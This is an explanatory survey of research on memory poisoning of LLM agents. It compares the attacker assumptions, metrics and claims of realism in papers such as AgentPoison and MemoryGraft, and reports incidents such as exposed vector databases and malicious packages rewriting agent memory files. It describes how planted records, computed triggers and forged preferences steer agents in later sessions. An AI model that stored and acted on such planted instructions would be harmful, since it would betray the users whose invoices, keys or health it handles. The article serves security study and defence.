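# How realistic are the attackers assumed in research on agent memory poisoning?

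## How agent memory works and what a poisoning attack must achieve

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents that keep information from one session to the next. An AI agent here means a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, which are software functions that let it read email, search files or run code. The model works on the text in its context window, which is limited in size and does not carry over between sessions, so developers add a memory store, a database or set of files where the agent keeps information for later sessions. Someone who gets false or malicious content into that store may change what the agent does days or weeks later, for a user who saw nothing unusual.

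Researchers have demonstrated many memory poisoning attacks since 2024, and the powers they grant the attacker vary widely. In some papers the attacker can edit the memory database, while in others the attacker controls only a single web page. How much either attack matters for a particular agent depends on what the agent stores and how it later reuses it.

### One record, from conversation to later session

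Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, reduce long-term memory to a store $S$, a write function $W$ that turns text in the agent's context into a change to the store, and a retrieval function $R$ that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, arranges much the same parts in a loop:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

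Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $\pi$ is the language model, $x_t$ is the input (such as a user's message or a tool's output) and $g_t$ stands for the current goals. $R$ retrieves the parts of the memory $M_t$ that are relevant to the input. After the action, $U$ computes the next state of the memory from its current state, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. The agent's actions therefore affect what it stores, which in turn affects its later actions. According to Du, this is why one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

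*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that developers can attach to an agent, using the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy. Mem0 gives an LLM the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the conversation, and the LLM extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar facts already in the store. The LLM then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing. The system stores the user's diet as a short statement, which remains after the conversation ends and its text drops out of the context window. When the user asks for dinner ideas some sessions later, the system searches the store and places the statement in the model's context beside the question, so the agent doesn't suggest chicken.

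None of these steps checks whether the statement is true or who made it, so a false preference would be processed the same way as a true one. A false fact could also cause the delete operation to remove the true fact it contradicts.

### Finding a record by similarity

Most of the systems that researchers have attacked find records with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that texts close in meaning get vectors pointing in similar directions. To compare a query $q$ with a stored record $m$, the system computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors $e_q$ and $e_m$:

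$$s(q,m) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_m}{|e_q|\,|e_m|}$$

A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The system ranks all records by score and returns the top $k$. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets $k$ to 10.

Suppose a store holds three records, $k$ is 2, and the user asks what to cook tonight. The scores below are invented.

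| Record | Cosine with the query | Returned? |
|---|---|---|
| The user is vegetarian and avoids dairy | 0.68 | Yes |
| The user's kitchen has no oven | 0.55 | Yes |
| The user writes code in Rust | 0.07 | No |

Suppose an attacker adds a false record about food. If it scores 0.60, the model reads it instead of the note about the oven. If it scores 0.40, it stays in the store unread until another query matches it more closely. The score depends on a record's subject and wording, not on where the record came from. An attacker therefore has to guess roughly what users will ask, and the false record has to compete with every ordinary record on the same subject.

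An attacker can avoid this guessing by using a trigger, a word or phrase that causes the agent to retrieve the planted record when it appears in a later query. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) computed triggers that move any query containing them into a region of the vector space that ordinary queries leave empty. Their planted records sit in the same region, so only queries containing the trigger retrieve them. For the attack to work, someone has to get the trigger into the victim's query.

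### What different designs store

The oldest design keeps raw logs of past tasks. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that use this design, including one that answers questions about medical records. Each entry in that agent's log holds a query, the reasoning steps and the code that the agent generated. When a similar query arrives, the agent retrieves a few old entries and uses them as worked examples, so a bad entry does harm when the agent imitates it.

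Mem0 stores facts that an LLM extracts, so the LLM rewords an attacker's text before it is stored. A-MEM, built by Xu and colleagues, keeps linked notes. Each note holds the original content, a timestamp, links to related notes, and keywords, tags and a description written by an LLM. A new note can also lead the LLM to rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of related notes, so one planted note may alter how the system describes older, legitimate ones. Graph memories break text into entities, such as "Alice" and "San Francisco", and relationships between them, such as "lives in". The graph version of Mem0 marks a contradicted relationship as invalid but keeps it, so that the agent can still reason about what used to be true.

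Several widely used agents simply keep their memory in text files that they edit. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for the Hermes agent, describes two such files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters. At the start of every session, the software copies both files in full into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user speaks). Text in these files therefore reaches the model in every session without a similarity search, until the agent or the user removes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and opens more detailed notes only when it needs them.

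According to its documentation, OpenClaw, another agent that writes its memory as text files, loads a file of durable facts at the start of each session and retrieves older daily notes through a search that combines vector similarity with keyword matching. Dash and colleagues, who tested OpenClaw, report that it retrieves memory only when the agent calls the search tool, though the two accounts may describe different versions. The difference matters a great deal when judging an attack. Under the documented design, a line planted in the file of durable facts would reach every session, while one in an old daily note would have to match a query. Du calls stores that combine several designs, as the documented one does, the norm in production.

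### Four ways a write starts

Getting a malicious entry into the memory store is a separate problem from making the agent retrieve it later. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels for writing to memory by what triggers the write and what determines the text the agent stores.

The simplest way for a user to add something to an agent's memory is to ask the agent to remember it. This method is vulnerable because an LLM receives the user's messages, web pages and tool outputs as one run of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. A web page that contains a request to remember something can therefore have the same effect as a request from the user.

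In the second channel, the system prompt contains a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant or useful, and the model applies this rule to each piece of incoming content. According to Nous Research, Hermes saves preferences, corrections and completed work without the user asking. An attacker can therefore use this channel without giving any instruction, by supplying a statement that looks worth saving.

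Compaction, the third route into long-term memory, happens when a conversation grows too long for the context window or when the session ends. The agent condenses the history and can save some of it to long-term memory in the process. OpenClaw runs a silent extra turn just before compaction that reminds the agent to save important context. If the history includes a stranger's document, the agent may save parts of that too. It is less clear how this works in Hermes. Dash and colleagues say Hermes compacts memory at a threshold of 2,200 characters, but Nous Research says that memory does not compact automatically. Instead, a write over the limit returns an error, and the agent must then shorten or remove entries itself.

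Last, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. They can do this after an unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user. Dash and colleagues treat procedures as a higher-impact target than facts, because a stored procedure gives the agent steps to carry out, while a fact informs the model's reasoning.

Only the first of these channels gives the attacker much control over wording. In the other three, the model writes the entry and may not preserve the attacker's point. When Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes, the share of attempts that left malicious content in memory varied widely by method and agent.

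### Storage, retrieval and influence

A poisoning attack has to get its content stored, have the system retrieve that content in a later session, and then have the content influence what the agent does. (Dash and colleagues instead split storage into starting a write and controlling its content, and treat influence as part of retrieval.) Each stage has its own measure. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the planted content is stored, and the retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which it comes back into the agent's context. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, which is hard to interpret without knowing which tests the researchers counted.

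Any one of the stages can fail while the others succeed. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted malicious text once, in a tool's output, and followed it through five memory systems that already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. Mem0 stored some recognisable part of the text in only 48% of runs, perhaps because its extraction step drops or generalises such material. Graphiti, a graph system, stored it in every run but retrieved it in just 5% of later sessions. In a separate run they inspected, Graphiti had kept the planted text word for word, but its search returns relationships drawn from the text, and those omitted the instruction. When Graphiti did retrieve the text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 29% of those sessions, so retrieval was the main obstacle. Letta, which keeps memory in layers, retrieved the text in about 200 later sessions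 (8%), and the agent acted on it in none of them.

The same gaps appear outside laboratory attacks. Nous Research warns that a model, especially a small one, may say it has saved something without ever calling the tool that writes the file. Claude Code keeps index lines beyond the loading limit on disk but doesn't load them into the session. Anthropic describes memory as context and "not enforced configuration", so the model can read a note and still not follow it. This last gap also limits attackers with extensive access. Chen and colleagues, who could write to the database and place the trigger in the query, report 82% success at retrieval and 63% end to end.

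### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it as data and follow it as an instruction. Memory poisoning often begins with such an injection. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but the email is gone from its context when the session ends, whereas an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice. The attacker then needs only one successful write to memory, while an ordinary injection must be present each time.

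Persistence also makes the attack harder, because the text has to survive storage and retrieval. In runs that began with an empty memory and used text not tuned to the memory system, Yang and colleagues found that agents using A-MEM carried out the attacker's aim in 25% of the sessions in which they first read the text and in 21% of later sessions. For Mem0, the figures were 21% and 8%. Even so, 46% of the A-MEM runs had at least one later session in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, A-MEM's rate in later sessions rose to 44%, compared with 19% in the sessions in which agents first read the text.

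An agent that acts on a planted record may also write the result into memory as a new record, which remains after the original is deleted. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the session in which the content enters memory ends before the harmful action begins, so a defense that checks one session at a time never covers both.

### Three kinds of attacker

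A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In research on agent memory poisoning, threat models differ most in the access they give the attacker. A direct-write attacker, which Chen and colleagues assume, can insert records into the memory store without going through the agent. A query-only attacker can only send the agent messages as an ordinary user and read its replies. Dong and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who reaches the victim through a memory store shared by several users. An outside-content attacker never talks to the agent but controls something it reads, such as an email, web page or document. Dash and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both study this kind. Lin and colleagues classify the literature in nearly the same way.

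How much an attacker must do depends on the type of attacker. A direct-write attacker can store the record directly, and then only needs the agent to retrieve it and be influenced by it. Query-only and outside-content attackers must also get the agent to write the record itself. An outside-content attacker has to wait for the agent to open the email or page, and never sees a reply.

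## Reading the attacker assumptions in a published paper

An attacker's access is only one part of a threat model, and two papers on the same kind of attacker can describe very different risks. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only publish web pages. Yet in its test of a searchable memory, the agent first works through 300 tasks designed to make it visit the attacker's page. The attacker in *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) needs only one email, but knows the agent's system prompt and how its memory works. Someone who runs an email assistant might be exposed to one of these attacks and not the other.

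### The questions to ask

It helps to split a threat model into separate questions and look for the answers in the description of the experiments as well as in the "threat model" section.

- How does the content enter the memory store, and does the agent save it as it stands or rewrite it first?
- Whose memory is it?
- What does the attacker know about the embedding model, the language model, the stored records and future queries?
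- How many ordinary records does the store hold when the attack begins?
- Does the victim's query have to contain a trigger?
- How many attempts does the attacker get?

Attacks often reach the memory store only if the agent takes a particular action. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot change the store directly but can supply a document containing program code, such as a software project's README file. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory store and saves it to disk. An agent that reads such files without running the code would be safe from this attack, and an attacker whose code the agent does run could probably do worse things than edit its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) requires much less of the agent, which only has to process an incoming email or calendar invitation and then writes it to memory in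 some form.

Who can be harmed depends on who owns the memory. In Dong and colleagues' attack, the attacker is an ordinary user who can affect other people only through a shared memory store. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to reach a victim. If an agent keeps one memory for a workplace chat channel, any member of the channel can post the false content. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to plant the content in a web page, document or email that the victim's agent will read.

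An attacker may need several kinds of knowledge, and threat models often cover only one or two of them. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the victim's embedding model, although they also test their triggers on other embedding models. Their method for computing a trigger also requires the centres of the clusters that ordinary records form in the vector space. To find those, an attacker needs the records or a good substitute, which the threat model doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the victim's model and runs a surrogate locally instead. Torres and colleagues make the same assumption, and in their experiments the surrogate differs from the victim's model.

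Future queries are harder to know, and most attackers have to guess them. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can write plausible queries on the chosen subject and word the false record to resemble them. Dong and colleagues' attacker needs a specific term that the victim will use, such as a patient number. Torres and colleagues distinguish outsiders, who know only what is public, from insiders such as employees and contractors, who also know colleagues' names and current projects.

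Papers use "black-box" to describe attackers with different levels of knowledge. For Yang, He and colleagues, it means that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, the memory or the user's history. Pulipaka and colleagues also exclude knowledge of the system prompt and of how memories are written and retrieved. Piet and colleagues call their target models black-box because the attacker has no access to the weights, but they grant the attacker full knowledge of the system prompt, the memory design and the tools. They defend this as an upper bound, since a defense that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a weaker one. They add that a real attacker could learn much of this by setting up a similar agent and probing it. These are sound reasons for testing a defense this way, but for estimating risk, the reported success rates are a ceiling for attackers who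 know less.

Triggers also vary too much for a yes-or-no answer. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both compute an unusual phrase that must appear in the victim's query. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise, or matching it to the victim's habits. In Dong and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a patient number, which the victim supplies without prompting. Piet and colleagues' planted record takes effect when a sensitive topic, such as tax or health, comes up. Relying on a topic that the user will raise anyway demands far less of the attacker than getting a particular phrase into someone else's query.

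An attacker can try attacks on the victim's live agent, where its operator could notice them, or rehearse on a copy, where the operator wouldn't see them. Piet and colleagues' attacker sends the victim one email, after an automated search has tried many candidate emails on a test version of the agent and revised the ones that failed. Pulipaka and colleagues also search automatically, looking for one template that works with many documents and many false memories. They choose the final version by its success on assistants that weren't used in the search. Dong and colleagues make their attempts on the live agent, using 10 or 15 attack queries for each victim and shortening each query in four or five steps.

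### Eight papers compared

The table gives each paper's answers. A dagger marks a condition that appears in the paper's method, experiments or limitations but is missing from its threat model or described differently there.

| Paper | Way in | Whose memory | What the attacker knows | Store at the start | Trigger | Amount planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Inserts records directly | The agent's database | The embedding model in full; vectors of ordinary records† | 23,000, 10,000 or 700 records | A computed phrase | 20, 4 or 2 records |
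| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary queries; two of three agents save every run† | Shared by all users | A term the victim will use | Empty, or four records | The victim's own term | 10 or 15 attack queries per victim |
| Srivastava and He | A document whose code the agent runs | Shared across sessions and users | Which files the agent will read† | 100 ordinary records, supplied by the same document | None | 10 records |
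| Yang, He and colleagues | A web page | The victim agent's | Nothing about the model, memory or user history | 3,000 entries in the searchable memory | None | 300 tasks that lead to the page† |
| Wang and colleagues | Chat or outside content; the main tests use chat† | Shared, or the victim's own | A surrogate embedding model | 2,000 records | A computed phrase | One record |
| Torres and colleagues | An email or calendar invitation | The victim's own | A surrogate embedding model; public or inside information | A simulated five-day work week | None, but a matching request | One message |
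| Piet and colleagues | An email | The victim's own | System prompt, memory design and tools | A generated history of many sessions | A sensitive topic | One email, tuned beforehand |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document, web page or similar | The victim's own | Plausible future queries | Ordinary records in some tests | None, but a related query helps | One document; later stages start with the record in place† |

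Two other studies of attackers who work through outside content vary some of the assumptions. *MemoryDojo* varied how full the memory was and whether the attack text was tuned to the memory system, and Dash and colleagues compared different ways of getting the agent to write to memory.

### Assumptions that sit in the experiments

In Dong and colleagues' threat model, the user gives feedback after each task, and the agent uses it to decide whether to save the run. In the experiments, only the shopping agent saves runs selectively. The medical-records agent and a question-answering agent that the researchers built save every run, because no user is there to judge the results. The shopping and question-answering agents start with an empty memory, and the medical agent starts with four records. The researchers then mix ordinary queries with the attacker's in random order, so the memory fills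 up somewhat before the test. There are 50 ordinary queries each for the shopping and medical agents and 30 for the question-answering agent.

The four records matter because Chen and colleagues attacked the same medical agent but enlarged its memory to 700 records. They wanted a harder test, because almost every attack they tried succeeded against a memory that small. The two papers' results for this agent therefore come from memories of very different sizes, which a reader comparing only the success rates would miss. Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary queries, and on one of their two medical data sets the attack weakened as that number grew.

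A large memory store can also be less of an obstacle to the attacker than it looks. Srivastava and He's memory holds 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones, but the attacker's document supplied all 110. They wrote the ordinary records to resemble typical data-analysis work and wrote the 12 test queries by hand. Records built up over months of real use might compete more strongly with the poisoned ones, or less strongly, and we can't tell which from this experiment. In their limitations section, they describe the attack as close to a white-box setting because the attacker knows which files and scripts the agent will take in, although they stress in their threat model that the attacker has no privileged access.

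How readily an agent saves what it reads can determine the result of an experiment. Torres and colleagues state their assumption about this in their description of the system, where the agent watches the inbox and writes each interaction to memory as a summary, a set of facts, a record of useful steps or the full text. Their injection rate of about 98% therefore applies to agents that try to save something from every message. Of the five memory systems they tested, only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it, fell below 100%. The figure doesn't account for the extra hurdle an attacker would face if the agent first had to decide whether an email was worth remembering.

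It is also easy to miss what a paper assumes about the victim's behaviour. Yang, He and colleagues describe a single exposure to a malicious page in their conclusion, and their two case studies, on a healthcare agent and a shopping agent, each start from one. They report no success rates for the case studies. Their rates come from experiments with repeated visits, using three baited tasks for an agent that keeps only its recent history and 300 for one that searches a database. In their threat model, they mention only pages that the agent "may read during a benign session", which sounds like a matter of chance. The experiments don't address how often a real agent would land on the attacker's page.

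Researchers built many of the test agents themselves. Yang, He and colleagues built an agent that puts the task, the web content and the retrieved memory into one short prompt and has a tool that runs commands on the computer. Piet and colleagues built a simulated email assistant with six email tools. Building an agent gives researchers control over the experiment and lets them swap one memory system for another, but the agent may lack the confirmation steps and filters of a commercial product.

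Some papers also test their attacks on real software, and the details of those tests matter as much as the results. Pulipaka and colleagues entered some of their attacks by hand into the public web interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. The target memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases for both ChatGPT and Claude, but they had chosen these cases from attacks that had already succeeded. In the main experiments, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled the memory tool itself, it stored the false memory in only 6.5% of tests aimed at the agent's later actions. The manual test shows that the attack can work on the deployed product, but it is weak evidence of how often a new attempt would succeed.

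Wang and colleagues tested Hermes through its ordinary chat interface. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference, then opened a new session and sent medical queries that contained the trigger. This test shows whether Hermes will store such a preference and act on it later, but not how a stranger would get it into someone else's Hermes, because the attacker and the user were the same person.

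### What counts as an injection

Dong and colleagues report an average injection rate of 98.2%, and Torres and colleagues report about 98%, but the two rates measure different events. Dong and colleagues count an injection as successful when the agent produces the target reasoning in reply to an attack query. In the two agents that save every run, that reasoning is also stored, but an agent that saves selectively could produce it without storing it. Torres and colleagues check the memory store itself and count a success if the attacker's content is still there after the memory system has processed the message.

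Other papers check the memory store but use different criteria for success. Wang and colleagues require both the trigger and the harmful content to be present. Pulipaka and colleagues use an LLM to judge whether the stored memory has the same meaning as the one the attacker wanted. In *MemoryDojo*, a recognisable part of the planted text is enough.

These rules can give opposite results for the same attack. Suppose an email claims that invoices for one project, identified by a code word, should go to a new address. The memory system drops the code word and saves only that invoices go to the new address. Under the *MemoryDojo* rule this counts as an injection, because part of the text survived. Under Wang and colleagues' rule it is a failure, because the code word, which is the trigger, is gone. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge could reach either result, depending on whether it treats the project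 as essential to the meaning. Yet the outcome may be worse for the victim than what the attacker planned, because the saved memory covers every invoice.

Yang, He and colleagues report the number of copies of the planted content in the database, while others report an injection rate. After the 300 baited tasks, the database held about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for simpler attacks. Dividing 240 by 300 gives 80%, which is an injection rate only if each successful visit left exactly one copy. Srivastava and He have no comparable figure, because once the agent runs their code, the poisoned records are certain to be in the store. An injection rate doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' attack, because the attacker inserts the records.

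The same care is necessary with retrieval. Suppose an agent retrieves five records and one of them is poisoned. Wang and colleagues would count a success, since they ask whether the poisoned record appears among the top $k$. Chen and colleagues would count a failure, because their measure requires every retrieved record to be poisoned. Srivastava and He would add one to a running total. If $p_i$ is the number of poisoned records among the $t_i$ records retrieved for query $i$, their measure is

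$$\text{PRP} = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

The paper reports that 23 of the 48 retrieved records (47.9%) were poisoned. This figure doesn't measure how many of the 12 queries retrieved at least one poisoned record. The paper also doesn't report how often the agent followed the records it retrieved.

### Each paper's claim to realism

In 2024, Chen and colleagues argued that direct insertion was a practical threat because an outside company may host an agent's memory, and an agent may rely on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. A year later, Dong and colleagues wrote that this assumption "faces a tremendous feasibility challenge" and proposed an attacker with only an ordinary user's access. In 2026, Torres and colleagues rejected both models as "impractical", arguing that the attacker needs access to either the memory store or the agent, and that access to the agent would require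 the user's credentials. Piet and colleagues also exclude malicious users and direct insertion from their study as less realistic.

Torres and colleagues' objection is right for the agent they have in mind, a single employee's personal assistant. It doesn't apply to the system Dong and colleagues describe, where the attacker has a legitimate account and all users share the same memory. Both papers can be correct about their own setting. A claim that an attacker is realistic is incomplete unless it names the kind of deployment, and these papers tend to criticise each other while assuming different kinds.

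Later authors can also overstate what an earlier attack needs. Torres and colleagues argue that the *Zombie Agents* attack works only if the agent stores the same content hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent. The searchable-memory results do come from a database with about 240 copies, but the experiments don't establish how few would have been enough. Torres and colleagues also wrongly say that Srivastava and He evaluated their attack on their own agent. Srivastava and He used DataInterpreter, an existing data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT project.

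An attacker who looks more realistic in one respect may be less realistic in another. Piet and colleagues no longer assume that the attacker can write to the memory store, but they add the assumption that the attacker knows the agent's design in detail. Wang and colleagues also drop write access, but their attack still requires an odd phrase to appear in the victim's query.

The papers disagree most sharply about how memory systems behave. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier work, including papers by Dong and colleagues and by Srivastava and He, for assuming that whatever a user says is stored unchanged. They say practical systems select what to store and rewrite it. Torres and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that current systems "store inputs without restriction", even though both groups tested A-MEM and Mem0.

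A control experiment by Wang and colleagues partly reconciles them. When they sent Mem0 the harmful content alone, with no trigger, it stored the content in 97% to 100% of attempts. When they simply joined a trigger to the content, both survived in only 49% to 58%. Mem0 therefore seems to store plausible false statements readily, but to keep a meaningless phrase attached to them much less reliably. This would make selective storage a serious obstacle for attacks that rely on a computed trigger, but a much smaller one for an attacker like the one Torres and colleagues assume, whose email only has to look like useful information about work.

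## Deciding whether an attacker could write to the memory store directly

The attacker in *AgentPoison* has partial access to the victim's database and can add a small number of records directly. Chen and colleagues call this the standard assumption in earlier work on similar attacks and defend it by pointing to third-party hosting and to editable sources such as Wikipedia.

### What the 80% and the 63% count

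*AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate of over 80% in its abstract and an average end-to-end rate of 63% in its introduction. The results section gives three measures, each averaged over three agents. One agent plans driving manoeuvres, one answers questions using Wikipedia passages, and one works with medical records. Every attacked query contains the trigger.

- **Retrieval, 81.2%:** the share of tests in which every record the agent retrieved was poisoned.
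- **Action, 59.4%:** among tests with successful retrieval, the share in which the agent produced the attacker's chosen action, such as a sudden stop.
- **Final effect, 62.6%:** the share of all tests in which the intended result followed, such as a collision.

The "over 80%" therefore matches the retrieval figure. Someone who wants to know how often the attack did damage should use the 63%.

The abstract also says that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on each agent, with poisoned records making up less than 0.1% of the store. The detailed results don't support the first claim for the question-answering agent or the second for the medical agent. Averaged over the four combinations of language model and retriever, retrieval succeeded in about 98% of tests on the medical agent and 81% on the driving agent, but only 64% on the question-answering agent. The medical agent's store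 held 700 ordinary records and two poisoned ones, so nearly 0.3% of its records were poisoned.

Even the 63% may overstate what the poisoned records caused. Chen and colleagues compared their attack with an older one, BadChain. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, BadChain filled the retrieved set with poisoned records in only 1.2% of tests and never produced the target action in those tests, yet the final effect occurred in 45.1% of tests overall. In some of these cases, only part of the retrieved set may have been poisoned. Others may have been ordinary mistakes, since this agent answered only 51% of questions correctly without an attack.

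Later papers sometimes combine these figures wrongly. Sharma (2026) writes in *SMSR* that a single poisoned entry among 23,000 was enough for 62% end-to-end success. The 62.6% end-to-end figure came from tests with 20, four or two poisoned records, depending on the agent. For a single record, Chen and colleagues report an average of 62.0% for retrieval alone.

### From an editable wiki to a private memory

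Chen and colleagues give Voyage AI, which sells embedding models, as their example of a third-party service. Computing vectors for a customer is different from storing the customer's records, so a hosted database would have been a better example. Even a hosted database doesn't give strangers write access, though. An attacker would still have to work for the host, break into it or steal a customer's key.

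The Wikipedia argument applies to only one of the three test agents. The question-answering agent searches 10,000 Wikipedia passages, so a malicious edit could reach it if the edit stayed online until someone copied the page into the knowledge base. The driving and medical agents retrieve records of past tasks, which are not on any public page that a stranger could edit. To show that Wikipedia is easy to edit, Chen and colleagues cite a paper about training datasets, which developers do collect from public pages.

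Someone who edits a wiki controls only outside content and can't write directly to an agent's private memory. The agent still has to visit the page and save something from it. The wiki argument is therefore a reason to worry about knowledge bases built from public pages, but it barely applies to an assistant's notes on its user.

*MAFIA* (2026), a paper on query-only attacks, says the assumption that attackers can write directly to the memory store is "rarely applicable" to deployed agents because outside users lack database privileges. This holds for databases with working access controls, but some databases accept connections from anyone.

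### Databases and agents open to the internet

Chroma is an open-source vector database, which stores pieces of text with their vectors so that a program can search them by similarity. It doesn't require a login unless the operator turns this on. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases that anyone on the internet could reach, and 406 of them returned data without a login. The survey only read data, but UpGuard points out that anonymous users can also change records in such a database. It built a demonstration in which an attacker adds misleading documents, removes correct ones and replaces others.

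Most of the 406 databases seemed to be experiments with little unusual data. Several of those in real use were knowledge bases of rental property details for chatbots to consult, which are closer to Chen and colleagues' Wikipedia passages than to an agent's private memory. One database was more like an agent's memory, because its owner had filled it with old customer-support conversations for a chatbot to draw on.

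Other investigations found the same problem in other products. LeakIX scanned for six kinds of search and vector database and found uranium-mining documents that anyone could search (*What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026*, 2026). Orca Security found databases without logins that held medical records and passwords. Neither LeakIX nor Orca reported how many of the databases belonged to agents.

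*InferD* (2026) attributes this sort of exposure to AI software designed for a trusted network, which the operator has to provide. It cites a study of 320,102 publicly reachable LLM services, many with no authentication. Those services run models, not memory stores, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many memory stores are exposed.

Researchers have also counted exposed copies of OpenClaw, the agent that keeps its memory in text files. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but some operators put it on the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted these copies by searching for the titles of their control pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* describe separate scans by the security company SecurityScorecard. Higher figures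 followed, and longform.social attributes the differences between the figures to the dates and methods of the counts. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports a later count for Chroma by TrendAI Research.

| What researchers counted | When | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma databases reachable from the internet | April 2025 | 1,170 | UpGuard |
| Chroma databases that returned data without a login | April 2025 | 406 | UpGuard |
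| Chroma servers exposed to the internet | September to December 2025 | 2,500 | FoxxeLabs |
| OpenClaw control pages | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Censys |
| Exposed OpenClaw instances | Early 2026 | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| OpenClaw instances on which an attacker could run commands | Early 2026 | 12,812 | Techzine |
| OpenClaw instances, Censys' later count | 31 March 2026 | 63,070 | longform.social |

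None of these figures is a count of memory stores that a stranger could write to. A visitor who reaches an OpenClaw control page may still need an access token. On the 12,812 instances where an attacker could run commands, the attacker could edit the memory files, along with almost everything else on the machine. The counts show that operators often leave AI systems exposed, but they don't give the probability that a particular agent's memory is open. Operators can more easily check their own agent by testing whether its database accepts a connection without a login.

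### Malicious packages and skills

Developers build software from packages, which are ready-made code that they download from public registries. A package can run its own code during installation, with the permissions of the person who installs it. If that person also runs a coding agent, the package can usually edit the agent's files.

Attackers have already used this route. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May on TrapDoor, a campaign that the security company Socket found had spread more than 34 malicious packages through three registries. Several packages ran a script that stole passwords and keys, then tried to maintain its access to the machine, in part by changing CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, where developers keep standing instructions for coding agents. These files differ from notes that an agent writes for itself, but planted text in either can influence later sessions.

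The attackers also tried to get files with hidden instructions into well-known AI projects by proposing changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. This method doesn't require a malicious program to run, but a maintainer must accept the change or an agent must read it. Socket thinks the attackers were testing whether this would work. The article gives no count of infected computers or of agents that followed the instructions.

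Add-ons for agents carry the same risk. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes an OpenClaw skill (a downloadable extension) whose installer adds lines to two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs. The lines can remain after the user deletes the skill. The skill's creator presents it as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread among agents, so the case proves that the method exists but doesn't show that criminals have used it.

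Researchers at Cisco carried out this attack from start to finish in Claude Code. A user asked the agent to set up a software project, the agent offered to install its packages, and the user agreed. Code in the project then overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. When the researchers later asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended putting it in the source code, where others could read it, and gave no warning. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives them less authority over the model but doesn't stop a package from editing the files.

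In a Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), one of the Cisco researchers discusses how a single poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). The written account of the test shows the poisoned memory persisting across projects, sessions and restarts on one machine, and mentions a developer's teammates only as people who might be affected.

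In Srivastava and He's attack, the agent runs code from a document. This works much like a malicious package, and *MAFIA* groups the attack with direct writing to the memory store.

### Stolen credentials and insiders

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw files, including the access token for the agent's gateway, the program users connect through. With the token, an attacker could connect to the agent remotely if the victim had left its network port open. The malware collected many kinds of files and wasn't built to target OpenClaw. The case shows that thieves obtain such credentials, but nobody reported that they used them to change the agent's memory.

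Software can also expose a key. According to PointGuard AI, versions of the AnythingLLM application before 1.10.0 revealed the key to their vector database to anyone who requested a particular web address. An attacker could use such a key without running code on the computer that hosts the agent.

Sometimes an attacker can write to the memory store directly because they have access to the whole computer. Claw Times, drawing on an interview in VentureBeat, describes a seller who offered access to a chief executive's machine, where OpenClaw kept its memory in unencrypted text files. A buyer could rewrite those files, but could also read the executive's documents and watch the agent at work.

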